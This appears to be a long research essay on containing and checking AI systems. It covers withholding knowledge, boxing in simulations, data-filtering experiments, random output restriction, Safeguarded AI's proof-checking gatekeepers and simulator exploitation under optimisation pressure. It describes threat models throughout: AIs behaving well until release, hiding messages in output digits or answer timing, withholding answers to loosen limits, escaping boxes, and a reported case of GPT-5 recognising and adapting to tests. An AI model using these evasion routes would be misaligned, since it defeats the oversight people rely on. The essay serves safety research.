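Even with perfectly clean data, an AI might learn about its surroundings from the computer it runs on. Davidad argues that developers can prevent this by making the computation deterministic, so that its result depends only on its inputs and not on where the computer is. They would give the program no clock, network connection or source of randomness, and use error-correcting memory so that memory errors don't change the result. This only stops information from getting in, and he accepts that computers leak information outwards in ways that are very difficult to prevent.

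Some commenters thought that even a deterministic program could learn something. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, rounding errors in the total can reveal how they divided the work. Others mentioned Spectre, an attack in which a confined program uses precise timing to read data it should not have access to. He replied that this requires a source of nondeterminism, such as a clock. A commenter suggested that an attacker might improvise a clock by repeatedly writing to memory until a bit flipped.

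According to davidad, large computing clusters have between 0.2 and 20 random memory faults per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. That gives an expected 0.0002 to 0.06 faults over the whole training run. Even if a fault occurred, the AI would learn nothing useful about life on Earth from it, because it would be random.

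*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* relies on this argument to put the probability of such leaks at zero, provided that developers choose the data carefully. Davidad's own claim is weaker, since he says that engineering is never completely free of faults. He also doesn't expect AI companies to take either precaution by default. The training data seem a much bigger problem than the hardware, because an AI that has read the internet doesn't need to deduce facts about people from rounding errors.

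### Hiding the AI's own situation

Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) proposes letting an AI learn about people while keeping it from learning about itself. The system would learn to predict something like the whole internet but have no concept of "me" in its world model. It might know from news reports that an AI project was using a particular supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it was that project.

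Such a system would not know that anyone was asking it questions. People would therefore need a separate program to search its world model for, say, the most likely story in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. If the story described a combination of two therapies, doctors could try that combination. Byrnes argued that the system would have no reason to manipulate people or protect itself, because it would not know that it was a physical thing with effects on the world.

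Byrnes noticed that the story might leave out an important detail, such as that the treatment also starts a plague, so people would have to ask follow-up questions. He also noticed that if the cure made the oracle famous, later news reports would describe the oracle. When someone then asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most plausible story might be that the oracle in Mexico finds one, so the system would be predicting its own answer. He suggested asking instead for a cure discovered by people without access to any AI oracle.

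Byrnes called the post preliminary brainstorming and later withdrew its claim that any deterministic computation is self-unaware. He also realised that the ideal predictor he had used as an example, which searches for the program that best fits the data, might find one that is self-aware. One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said that nobody knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better if it knows that it does, so training for accurate predictions might produce the concept that developers want to exclude.

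*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* proposes hiding an AI's situation from it by raising it in a virtual world, perhaps medieval or magical, with no computers, programming or mention of AI. The aim is to test the AI before its release, as in Hibbard's proposal, while it believes that nobody outside is judging it. The designers would leave out real religious texts, because an AI that thought a god was watching might behave well only for that reason. People would prepare its reading material, and three others would check each text for clues about the outside world.

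The post lists seven ways this could fail. A single mistake might reveal the outside world, and the AI could then behave well until people released it. It might also escape, lack enough reading material to become intelligent, or resent the deception once it found out. Scientific research adds another difficulty, because developers could not ask an AI to design a computer chip in a world without computers. They could ask it for a heat exchanger, but only one that made sense in that world.

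Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a very capable AI would remain deceived. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they criticise a plan to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations. Its advocates hope that the AI would never be sure it had reached the real world, and so would always behave. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI could recognise the real world because it is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist and contains far more computing power than the AI uses. The real world also reacts in ways that are hard to fake. For example, if the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, people might make a billion trades in response within a day.

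These arguments are strongest for an AI that eventually reaches the real world and can explore it. An exchanger network that receives only channel widths and scores could not compare its simulation with the real world. It might work out that its problems were artificial without learning anything about the people who set them. An AI trained in a rich virtual world would have many more chances to notice oddities, and its designers would need to explain away each one.

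### Experiments with filtered training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data can keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small language model to identify and keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

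The researchers then asked the models about the removed subjects. A model can sometimes guess multiple-choice answers without knowing the subject, and choosing the longest answer was correct 46% of the time on the original test. The researchers therefore also scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge outside biology, and they still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Developers can also add safeguards after the main training, but O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training or fewer are usually enough to undo them.

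However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody gave it to them. They did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when they could read the relevant abstract. An exchanger network that could read English might likewise learn about the firm's managers from a memo attached to its next task. Developers would have to control what the AI reads both during training and for as long as people use it.

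Filtering out human models would also be much harder than filtering out weapons biology. Papers about viruses contain distinctive words that a program can look for. Recipes, court judgments and football reports all contain evidence of what people want, but share no such vocabulary. A filter strict enough to remove that evidence would remove most of what people have written.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of withholding text about AI itself. They removed general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000 from the training data of another 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their filter flagged 9.30% of the main training data. They then told each model, filtered and unfiltered, that it was an AI assistant and described situations in which it could choose a good action or a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. On questions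 based on articles and podcasts, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On separate questions based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

Adding text lowered the rates more than removing it did. When Tice and colleagues kept the original data and added invented documents about AIs behaving well, amounting to about 1% of the total, the rates fell to 9% and 6%. The experiment does not show how a model would behave if it didn't know what an AI was, because the filter left basic knowledge of AI in place. It also tested small models choosing between two written options, which gives little indication of what a capable agent would do with real tools.

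The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes data filtering as effective against some undesired capabilities. But removing harmful material can also remove useful knowledge. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) notes, citing work by Rathi and Radford, that a model trained without medical content would be less capable in medicine. A STEM AI meant to cure diseases would almost certainly need some knowledge of the human body.

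Developers also now filter out far less than the octopus test would require. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model's developers removed duplicate text, sexually explicit material and sensitive personal information, and they plan to add filters aimed at individual harms. Neither the current nor the planned filters would keep a model from learning how people think.

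### Models that have already read the internet

A frontier model was almost certainly trained on text about AI safety tests, and it may use that knowledge to recognise its situation. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a METR finding from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's document about the model's safety. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested, and even adjusted its approach to the type of test. The finding does not include a rate, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

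Removing the knowledge after training looks difficult. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, a method that retrains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual pattern of activity inside the network. Unlike filtering, it made models worse at using dangerous information they had just been given. But the effect faded quickly when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, but still failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

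Developers who want an AI that knows nothing about people would therefore probably have to train one from scratch. This is feasible for an AI that designs heat exchangers, since the solver can generate as many practice tasks as the network needs. It is much less clear that it is feasible for a general research assistant, which would have to learn science from textbooks and papers that people wrote.

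A firm could also divide the work between two models. A frontier model would write the simulator and the practice tasks, and a new network never trained on human text would search for designs. The new network would have very little information about people, but the frontier model would have a great deal, so the firm's engineers would need to check the simulator's code as carefully as the designs.

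## How can the results that leave the simulation be limited and checked?

Withholding knowledge from an AI makes a dangerous goal less likely but does not rule one out. If the AI has no tools or other way to act, such a goal can affect the factory only through the results people take out of the computer. People can restrict those results without knowing what the AI has learned or what it is trying to do.

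### Simple limits on the output

The simplest restriction is a fixed format, such as the table of exchanger dimensions, which leaves no room for persuasive text. A short program can enforce it by rejecting anything except numbers within an agreed range.

Even a plain table can carry a hidden message. The last digits of the channel widths barely affect the heat transfer, so an AI could use them to pass information to another program or to a later copy of itself. Keeping the output short reduces this danger. Twenty dimensions of three digits each can carry about 200 bits, while a ten-page report of 30,000 characters can carry roughly a thousand times as much. But a short output can still do harm, since the recipe for a poison may take only a few lines.

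People can also take one answer per run and then restart the AI with no memory of it. This makes it harder for the AI to spread a plan over several outputs or to adjust to people's reactions. A commenter on a forum post by Simon Fischer, *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), pointed out that the AI can still choose whether to answer at all, which sends one bit per question. The commenter thought a kilobyte, which would take about 8,000 questions, might be enough to conquer the world. The commenter assumed that people would release every answer after a fixed time, so that delays could not carry information.

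Engineers can refuse to build any design they don't understand. Another commenter compared an unexplained invention to giving the Wright brothers a modern helicopter and watching them crash. Reading a design helps engineers catch mistakes and deliberate traps, but it gives less protection against an AI that knows what engineers tend to overlook.

### Allowing only a random few answers

Fischer's own proposal is meant for a powerful but untrustworthy AI. Such an AI finds very good answers to any problem that people can score, but may choose among them for reasons of its own. An engineer who reads the table cannot see why the AI picked it. Fischer would rule out nearly all possible answers at random, so that a dangerous one is very unlikely to remain.

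Let S be the satisficing set, which for the exchanger contains all the tables that meet the heat target at an acceptable cost. Let D be the dangerous set, the members of S that somebody would regret using because they also serve another goal. A table in D might include a thin wall, placed to burst in a way that helps the AI. Before the AI starts, people draw up a random list of allowed outputs, R, which includes each possible output with the same probability p. The AI must then return an output that is in both S and R.

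If chance decides separately for each output, the probabilities are:

P(R contains no dangerous output) = (1 − p)^|D| ≈ exp(−p|D|)

P(R contains some satisficing output) = 1 − (1 − p)^|S| ≈ 1 − exp(−p|S|)

Here |D| and |S| are the numbers of outputs in the two sets. Suppose |S| = 2^60, |D| = 2^30 and p = 2^−45. The expected number of dangerous outputs in R is 2^30 × 2^−45 = 2^−15, so the chance that R contains any is about 1 in 33,000. The expected number of satisficing outputs is 2^15, or 32,768, so R almost certainly contains at least one. Whichever one the AI picks will almost certainly be harmless.

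Nobody could write out a list that long, so Fischer uses a hash function, a rule that turns any output into a whole number from 0 to m − 1 in a way that looks random. An output is in R if its number is 0, which makes p equal to 1/m. People choose the function at random, and a computer can check any output almost instantly. The functions he recommends guarantee independence only between pairs of outputs, so he proves slightly different limits. The chance that R contains a dangerous output is at most |D|/m, and the chance that it contains no satisficing one is less than m/|S|. With the numbers above, both limits are about 1 in 33,000.

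If people made p even smaller, say 2^−58, R would contain about four satisficing outputs, and the AI would have hardly any choice left. Fischer notes that when only about one such output remains, the result is close to a random pick from S. He compares this to a quantilizer, a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one. People still need the AI because they have no efficient way to find members of S themselves.

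The restriction makes the AI's task much harder. With p = 2^−45, the rule allows only one good table in 35 trillion. An AI that spent a second producing each good table would need about a million years of computing time to find one that passed. p has to be small enough that the AI cannot instead alter the last digits of a single good table until one version passes, because the same method would also work for a dangerous design. Fischer suggests telling the AI which hash function people have chosen, so that it can search more efficiently. He also thinks a less strict rule may be enough for an AI of limited ability, because dangerous outputs only have to be too hard for that AI to find.

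The calculation assumes that most satisficing outputs are safe, so people should not set the threshold so high that a good score stops reflecting what they want. It also assumes that dangerous outputs are much rarer than satisficing ones. Fischer argues that an output is dangerous only if something has selected it for a different goal, and that highly optimised outputs are rare. In his software example, programs with a hidden backdoor that depends on an obscure compiler fault should be very rare among all the programs that do the same job.

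People also have to choose p without knowing the size of either set. Fischer says he doesn't know exactly how to do this, but he expects a wide range of values to work because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise. He suggests estimating |S| from easier problems with known solutions.

Engineers who receive no answer may conclude that p was too small and raise it. A deceptive AI could exploit this by withholding good answers until p is high enough to allow a dangerous one. Fischer would compare several different AIs to detect this, though he accepts that they might all follow the same strategy. A commenter advised engineers to stop using any AI that withholds answers.

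### When good answers are often dangerous

The writer Gwern objected that an answer can be dangerous even if nothing selected it for being dangerous. In his example, a research team asks an AI for a plan to cure cancer and checks it closely for signs of treachery. The plan is honest, but it sets up a database with a default password. Overnight, strangers find the database, copy the AI itself and remove its safety training. The AI knows that people often make this mistake, but the mistake has no effect on the cure. Gwern argued that insecure plans vastly outnumber secure ones because security takes deliberate work.

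Fischer mostly accepted the distinction between harm that an AI plans and harm that it fails to prevent. He still thought it would be extremely useful to remove planned harm, because people would then be defending themselves against accidents and other people instead of a superintelligent opponent. In Gwern's example, people could keep the AI's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on another. For some ambitious goals, a large share of the good plans might involve giving the AI more freedom. Fischer said it was overwhelmingly important not to use his method for those goals, and he considered this a common limitation of methods that avoid searching for the best answer.

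The method's safety depends heavily on dangerous answers being rare. In the example above, about one good answer in a billion was dangerous. If the share were one in a thousand, |D| would be about 2^50, and the same value of p would leave about 32 dangerous outputs for the AI to choose from. Reducing p to 2^−58 would cut the chance of any dangerous outputs remaining to about 0.4%. No value of p can make the method much safer than picking a good answer at random.

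Gwern also argued that a single choice could be enough for a hostile AI. If two database programs were equally suitable, it could always choose the one that people more often leave insecure. Another commenter replied that an AI with two allowed outputs can't make that choice, because it can only choose between two complete plans selected at random. Fischer agreed. The reply is correct, but it doesn't help much when the weakness is common. If half of all good plans use the less secure database, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one of two random plans uses it.

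One commenter doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare for any task large enough to protect the world from other AIs, since such tasks usually involve technology that could also be used to take over. The commenter thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious work. Designing a heat exchanger seems to be work of this kind, because very few arrangements of metal channels could help an AI do anything else. Fischer considered the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody built an AI that needed it.

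### A model, a specification and a certificate

The Safeguarded AI programme is meant to provide information that Fischer's method does not, about what an allowed design would do once somebody used it. David "davidad" Dalrymple set out an early version of the programme's approach in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*.

The phrase "open agency" and many of the main ideas came from the researcher Eric Drexler. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues against combining planning, decisions, action and auditing in a single opaque process. An organisation that builds a factory gives these jobs to different people, who can hold one another to account. Davidad applies this principle by separating three activities: learning how the world works, planning, and acting.

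In his design, some AIs turn scientific data into a formal world model, which human experts review. Others help people write a safety specification in the same mathematical language. Another AI then searches for a policy, but only inside the model. A checking program has to establish that the policy meets the specification before anyone uses it. People deploy the policy for a limited period, after which they can replace it.

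The scientists won't know every fact that the model needs, so davidad uses a set of models instead of a single one. A policy passes if it is safe in all of them:

P(harm | policy, M) ≤ ε for every model M in the set

Here ε is the highest probability of harm that people will accept. If chemists disagree about how fast a coolant breaks down, the set includes both rates, and no one has to say how likely each is. A commenter who summarised the plan said the hope is that any harmful policy will look harmful in at least one of the models, while some useful policies will still pass in all of them.

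According to davidad, the plan depends on four hypotheses. People must be able to build a world model that is accurate enough and that they understand. They must be able to list features of the future whose absence would make a catastrophe very unlikely. A program must be able to check policies against this list soon enough to matter. Finally, developers must be able to train AIs that stop at a set time without making their influence permanent. He expects people to discover any false hypothesis before they deploy anything, so the plan would fail harmlessly.

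The plan does not depend on the planning AI having good intentions. A commenter described it as an elaborate boxing protocol, in which the hardware sits inside a signal-blocking cage and the AI can only propose policies within the formal model. Davidad argues that checking the policy could rule out bad behaviour whatever its cause, including an unintended learned goal. But the check can rule out only behaviour that the specification forbids.

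Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, calls the system that does this checking a "gatekeeper". He contrasts it with the usual safety tests, in which people ask an AI a finite number of questions and look for bad answers. These tests can prove that a problem exists, but passing them is little evidence about questions that nobody tried. A gatekeeper is supposed to give a guarantee that covers every starting condition the model allows.

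The guarantee is a certificate, extra information that lets a simple program confirm a difficult result. For example, the numbers 17 and 23 certify that 391 is not prime. Finding them takes some searching, but anyone can multiply them to check the claim. Dalrymple wants powerful AIs to search for proofs and a small, human-verified program to check them. An unreliable AI might then fail to find a proof, but it could not get a false one accepted.

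### A controller for a hot-water tank

Suppose the factory stores recovered heat in a tank of water, and the firm wants an AI to control the tank's cooling valve. With help from an AI assistant, the engineers write a world model. Incoming heat warms the water by between 0 and 2°C a minute, and opening the valve cools it by between 3 and 4°C a minute. The chance that the valve jams on any given day is at most 1 in 100,000. Because the model uses ranges, it covers many slightly different tanks.

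Next they write the specification. If the water starts the day at 80°C or less, the chance that it goes above 90°C that day must be no more than 1 in 10,000. A separate score rewards the controller for saving heat. The AI then trains a small neural network in the simulated tank. Once a minute, the network reads the temperature and decides whether to open the valve.

Another AI looks for a certificate and proposes a ceiling of 87°C. The checking program has to confirm that the water starts below the ceiling, that the ceiling is below 90°C, and that a working valve will never let the water cross it. If the water is below 85°C, one minute with the valve closed cannot take it past 87°C. If it is between 85°C and 87°C, the network always opens the valve, so the temperature falls by at least 1°C (2 − 3 = −1). The water can therefore go above 87°C only on a day when the valve jams. The chance of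 that is at most 1 in 100,000, a tenth of what the specification allows.

The checking program also has to confirm that the network always opens the valve between 85°C and 87°C. Because there are infinitely many temperatures in that range, the program can't test each one, but it can divide the range into short intervals and calculate limits on the network's output for each interval, dividing an interval again if the limits are too loose. If it finds that the network leaves the valve closed at 86.3°C, the developers can add that case to the training data and try again. Dalrymple's programme includes this kind of loop.

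After the check, the people responsible for the tank review the specification and decide whether to install the controller. Dalrymple also wants a monitor to compare the real system with the model during use. Suppose limescale builds up until an open valve cools the water by only 1°C a minute. Water at 87°C could then rise to 88°C in the next minute, although the model predicted no more than 86°C. The monitor would detect the difference and switch to a backup controller, which shuts off the incoming heat. The backup wastes energy but keeps the tank below 90°C.

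### Can a valid proof be misleading?

The monitor can detect limescale because its effect shows up in the thermometer readings, but it would miss a thermometer that read 5°C too low. The water could reach 92°C while the display showed 87°C, and every reading would agree with the model. The proof would still be valid, but only for a model in which the thermometer is accurate. Simulator exploitation makes such errors more dangerous.

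Davidad says he once made the same criticism of work by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on the grounds that a formal model is only a map of reality. He now thinks it plausible that people could make good enough maps, and that they will probably need a set of models to do so. But a set of models helps only with possibilities that somebody has thought of, so if nobody thinks about thermometer errors, all the models will leave them out.

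The difficulty grows with the size of the task. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie considered a model meant to protect humanity from a global catastrophe. They wrote that building it would be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, and that it was unclear how much of the living world and human civilisation the model would have to include. They thought a cautious policy would avoid risky experiments, so the model could leave out some advanced physics and would "only" need to cover quantum chemistry and everything above it.

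A commenter with years of experience in simulating quantum chemistry objected to the word "only". Existing methods cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor, and simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. The commenter did not think this ruined the whole plan, because an AI could give people recipes and predictions to test in experiments under tight security. This would return to the simpler arrangement in which people test each result without a guarantee in advance.

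Another commenter asked whether the model would have to contain every undiscovered security flaw in the computers it described. The discussion concluded that it would not. During training, developers could reject any action unless the model could show that it was very unlikely to exploit a flaw. This would favour simple policies that are easy to check, but it might rule out much of the useful work. The same commenter doubted that anyone would soon have a competitive method for doing this.

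The specification can also leave something out. A controller that held the tank at 40°C all day would satisfy the 90°C limit, but it would let *Legionella* bacteria multiply, which could kill people if the factory used the water for its showers. The certificate would not reveal the problem, because neither the model nor the specification included bacteria.

Davidad responds that a specification only has to forbid the worst outcomes and guarantee some minimum of good ones, not describe everything people value. Kolly and Segerie report that he compares this to keeping sound below 80 decibels, which protects people's ears even if nobody involved understands music. Davidad would also have several people review every part of the specification, and use AIs to look for situations that satisfy it but that people would hate. That search might well have found the bacteria. Kolly and Segerie thought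 an incomplete specification might be adequate for a few weeks but risky if people relied on it for decades.

A firm could combine a certificate with Fischer's method. The certified controllers would form the satisficing set, and a random rule would limit which of them the AI could return. This would make it harder for the AI to choose a controller that exploited a gap in the specification. It would not help with the bacteria if a large share of the certified controllers kept the water lukewarm.

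### The cost of proof

Proving that a real system is safe has usually taken a great deal of work. Nora Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. Neural networks pose a different difficulty because no programmer wrote their rules. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that checks on AIs that act over time still worked only in simple environments.

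Ammann thinks AI is changing how much work proofs take. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in a language that supports proofs, and proved that decompressing a file always restores the original data. These results show that AIs can already find useful proofs about software, but they don't establish how much work a proof about a factory would take. Ammann says that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

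Developers can sometimes avoid the proofs that take the most work. Dalrymple suggests running a fast checker alongside the controller to examine only the situations that arise. He also accepts a weaker certificate, based on a random calculation whose estimate approaches the correct probability with more computation. For the hot-water tank, such a calculation might estimate the chance of overheating from many simulated days. It would take less work than a proof, but it could miss a rare failure.

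Opinions differ on whether people could carry out the full version of davidad's plan in time. He expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie thought the major AI companies would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year. One commenter estimated the simulation would take closer to 60 years than six. Another thought davidad wanted too much rigour, and that a less precise model, combined with tests in varied simulated worlds, might give 80% confidence.

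### What the ARIA programme has done

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Dalrymple's plan was to challenge three common doubts: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI proven safe could not compete with ordinary AI, and that nobody would use such an AI even if it could compete. One group of teams would develop the modelling language and the software. A single research organisation would receive £18 million to train AIs to build models, find proofs and act as controllers. Other teams would then apply the results, for example to electricity grids, clinical trials or telephone networks.

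The mathematical work has gone ahead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* website lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's programme page also describes a team that studied the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in the field, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now working with companies on possible uses.

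ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning project, which would have run through 2026 and 2027, in late 2025. In an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every team that applied. The agency decided to spend more on the tools such models could use.

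In 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. ARIA said that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. A safer way to deploy AI offers less protection if other people can freely use dangerous models without its safeguards. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

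The new plan appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also attributes the change to countries having become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society better able to withstand attacks and failures, starting with cybersecurity. As a precedent, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme from 2012 to 2017 that produced verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter, which expert attackers could not break.

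Software is an easier place to start than a factory because a program follows exact rules that people can write down. A proof about a firewall still depends on a correct specification and on assumptions about the hardware, but it does not require a model of limescale build-up or human behaviour. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be strong evidence that AI can make proofs practical, but much weaker evidence that anyone can model the physical world well enough. As the tools improve, Ammann hopes to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices.

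ARIA offered £20 million for the cybersecurity work, with a deadline of 1 July 2026, and has since opened another call that accepts applications at any time. Teams will build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, and independent attackers will test each system. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the agency has not yet announced which teams it selected from the first call. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

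## What happens when the search is stronger than the simulation is accurate?

A certificate for the hot-water tank and a table of exchanger dimensions are only as reliable as the tank model and the solver used to produce them. Every solver makes some errors, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring design tends to pick one whose score the solver overestimated. The simulation gap is therefore usually wider for the chosen design than for an ordinary one, and it tends to widen as the search considers more designs.

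### How selection adds to the error

Let V be a design's true quality, X the solver's error, and U = V + X the simulated score. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average zero across all designs, so engineers who tested the solver on a random sample would find no bias. Suppose they then score a million designs and pick the one with the highest U.

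The variances of V and X add up, so U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 averages 4.86, so the winner scores about 4.86 × 1.41 = 6.9. Because quality and error vary equally, each supplies half of any given score on average:

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u / 2

The winner is therefore truly worth only about 3.4. Smaller searches have smaller gaps:

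| Designs searched | Winner's simulated score | Winner's true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The solver is the same in every row. The largest search still finds the best design in the table, although a perfect solver would have found one worth 4.86.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. In its example, quoted in the forum article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth 0, and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the option with that estimate falls short of it by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

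Strong selection also makes the ranking of the finalists less informative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that when quality and error are both normally distributed, raising the score threshold pushes the correlation between score and quality among the designs above it towards zero. They call this case benign when the selected designs still get better as the threshold rises. In the example above, the correlation is 0.71 across all designs but only about 0.2 among those that score above 6.9. The firm would do better to test several finalists than to rely on their order.

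### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors do limited damage because very large ones almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large errors are still rare, but their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Errors from solver faults may well be heavy-tailed, since dividing by a number close to zero can produce an error of almost any size.

Suppose that one exchanger design in 100,000 triggers a fault in the pressure calculation that adds 50 points to its score, whatever its true quality. A search through a thousand designs has a 99% chance of missing the fault, and it returns a design with a true quality of about 2.3. A search through a million designs finds about ten that trigger the fault and returns the highest-scoring of them, whose true quality averages only about 1, worse than the smaller search's result. If the bonus also varies widely from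 design to design, the design with the largest bonus wins, and its true quality averages about 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. It applies when error and quality are independent, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and the tail of the quality distribution is sufficiently lighter. Then:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

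However high the firm sets the threshold t, the designs that pass end up no better on average than designs picked at random. But if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, raising t does select better designs, and their average quality rises without limit if quality has no upper bound.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that preceded the paper, explains the difference by looking for the most likely way to reach a high total. With two normal variables, a total of 10 most likely comes from 5 and 5, because a single value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. With heavy tails, a high total more likely comes from one extreme value, usually from the variable with the heavier tail.

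"Catastrophic" here means only that selection achieves nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In an example of the strong form from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur where true quality is low. For one setting of their model, doubling the threshold cuts the average true quality to a quarter. An exchanger could behave this way if extremely thin walls both caused large solver errors and burst under pressure.

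Critics of the original post objected to its assumption that error and quality are independent. A solver may be accurate for the familiar designs that its programmers tested and wrong in any direction for strange ones. Even a solver that makes no errors on the best designs can mislead. In a counterexample from the discussion, the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary designs, whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. A hard search will then almost always return an ordinary design whose score is raised by a large error, because the scores of excellent designs are never raised this way.

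A firm can learn from these results what to worry about, but not which case it faces. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. A firm can infer little about a physics solver from that finding.

A satisficing rule helps if large errors are rare. In the example with the faulty pressure calculation, about 2,300 of the million designs score above 4 without triggering the fault. If the firm picks at random from all the designs that score above 4, it has less than a 1% chance of getting one of the ten that trigger the fault. The average true quality is about 2.2, roughly twice what the firm would get by taking the top-scoring design.

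### Cases of simulator exploitation

Researchers who evolve designs inside simulators have run into such faults for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors accumulated when something moved fast, so some creatures gained energy from the errors by twitching small body parts. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got near-perfect scores. The software was applying a force so large that the computer could not store the number and recorded it as zero, which the simulator treated as a gentle stop.

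William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The collection shows that many kinds of simulator have exploitable errors, but not how often a search finds them, because Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions.

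Language models have since found exploits of the same kind. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote programs that arrange solar panels on a roof. An optics simulator scored each arrangement by the energy it would collect on one summer day in Boston. The first search produced designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of the panels floated in mid-air.

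Brenner and colleagues added a check that every panel connects to the ground. The next search produced stacked panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator did not treat these as solid, so light passed through one panel and reached the next. After they fixed that fault too, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area. They found the exploits by inspecting the designs with the help of a coding agent. An exchanger that benefits from a slightly wrong friction coefficient would be harder to spot than a floating panel, because it looks like any other exchanger.

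A search can exploit careless scoring even when the simulated physics is accurate. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) presents a set of tasks in which language models design instruments that direct neutron beams, and a well-established simulator traces the neutrons. The researchers attacked their own scoring and found nine ways to earn points without designing anything. They also rejected four of their task designs because trivial methods, such as giving one fixed answer or copying limits from the instructions, could solve them.

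Learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on records of real events, can also fail when a search moves to designs unlike anything in those records. Their predictions there may be both confident and wrong. Learned reward models have a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a language model optimised for a reward model's scores began to do worse by the true measure once it had moved too far from its starting point.

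### What the simulation leaves out

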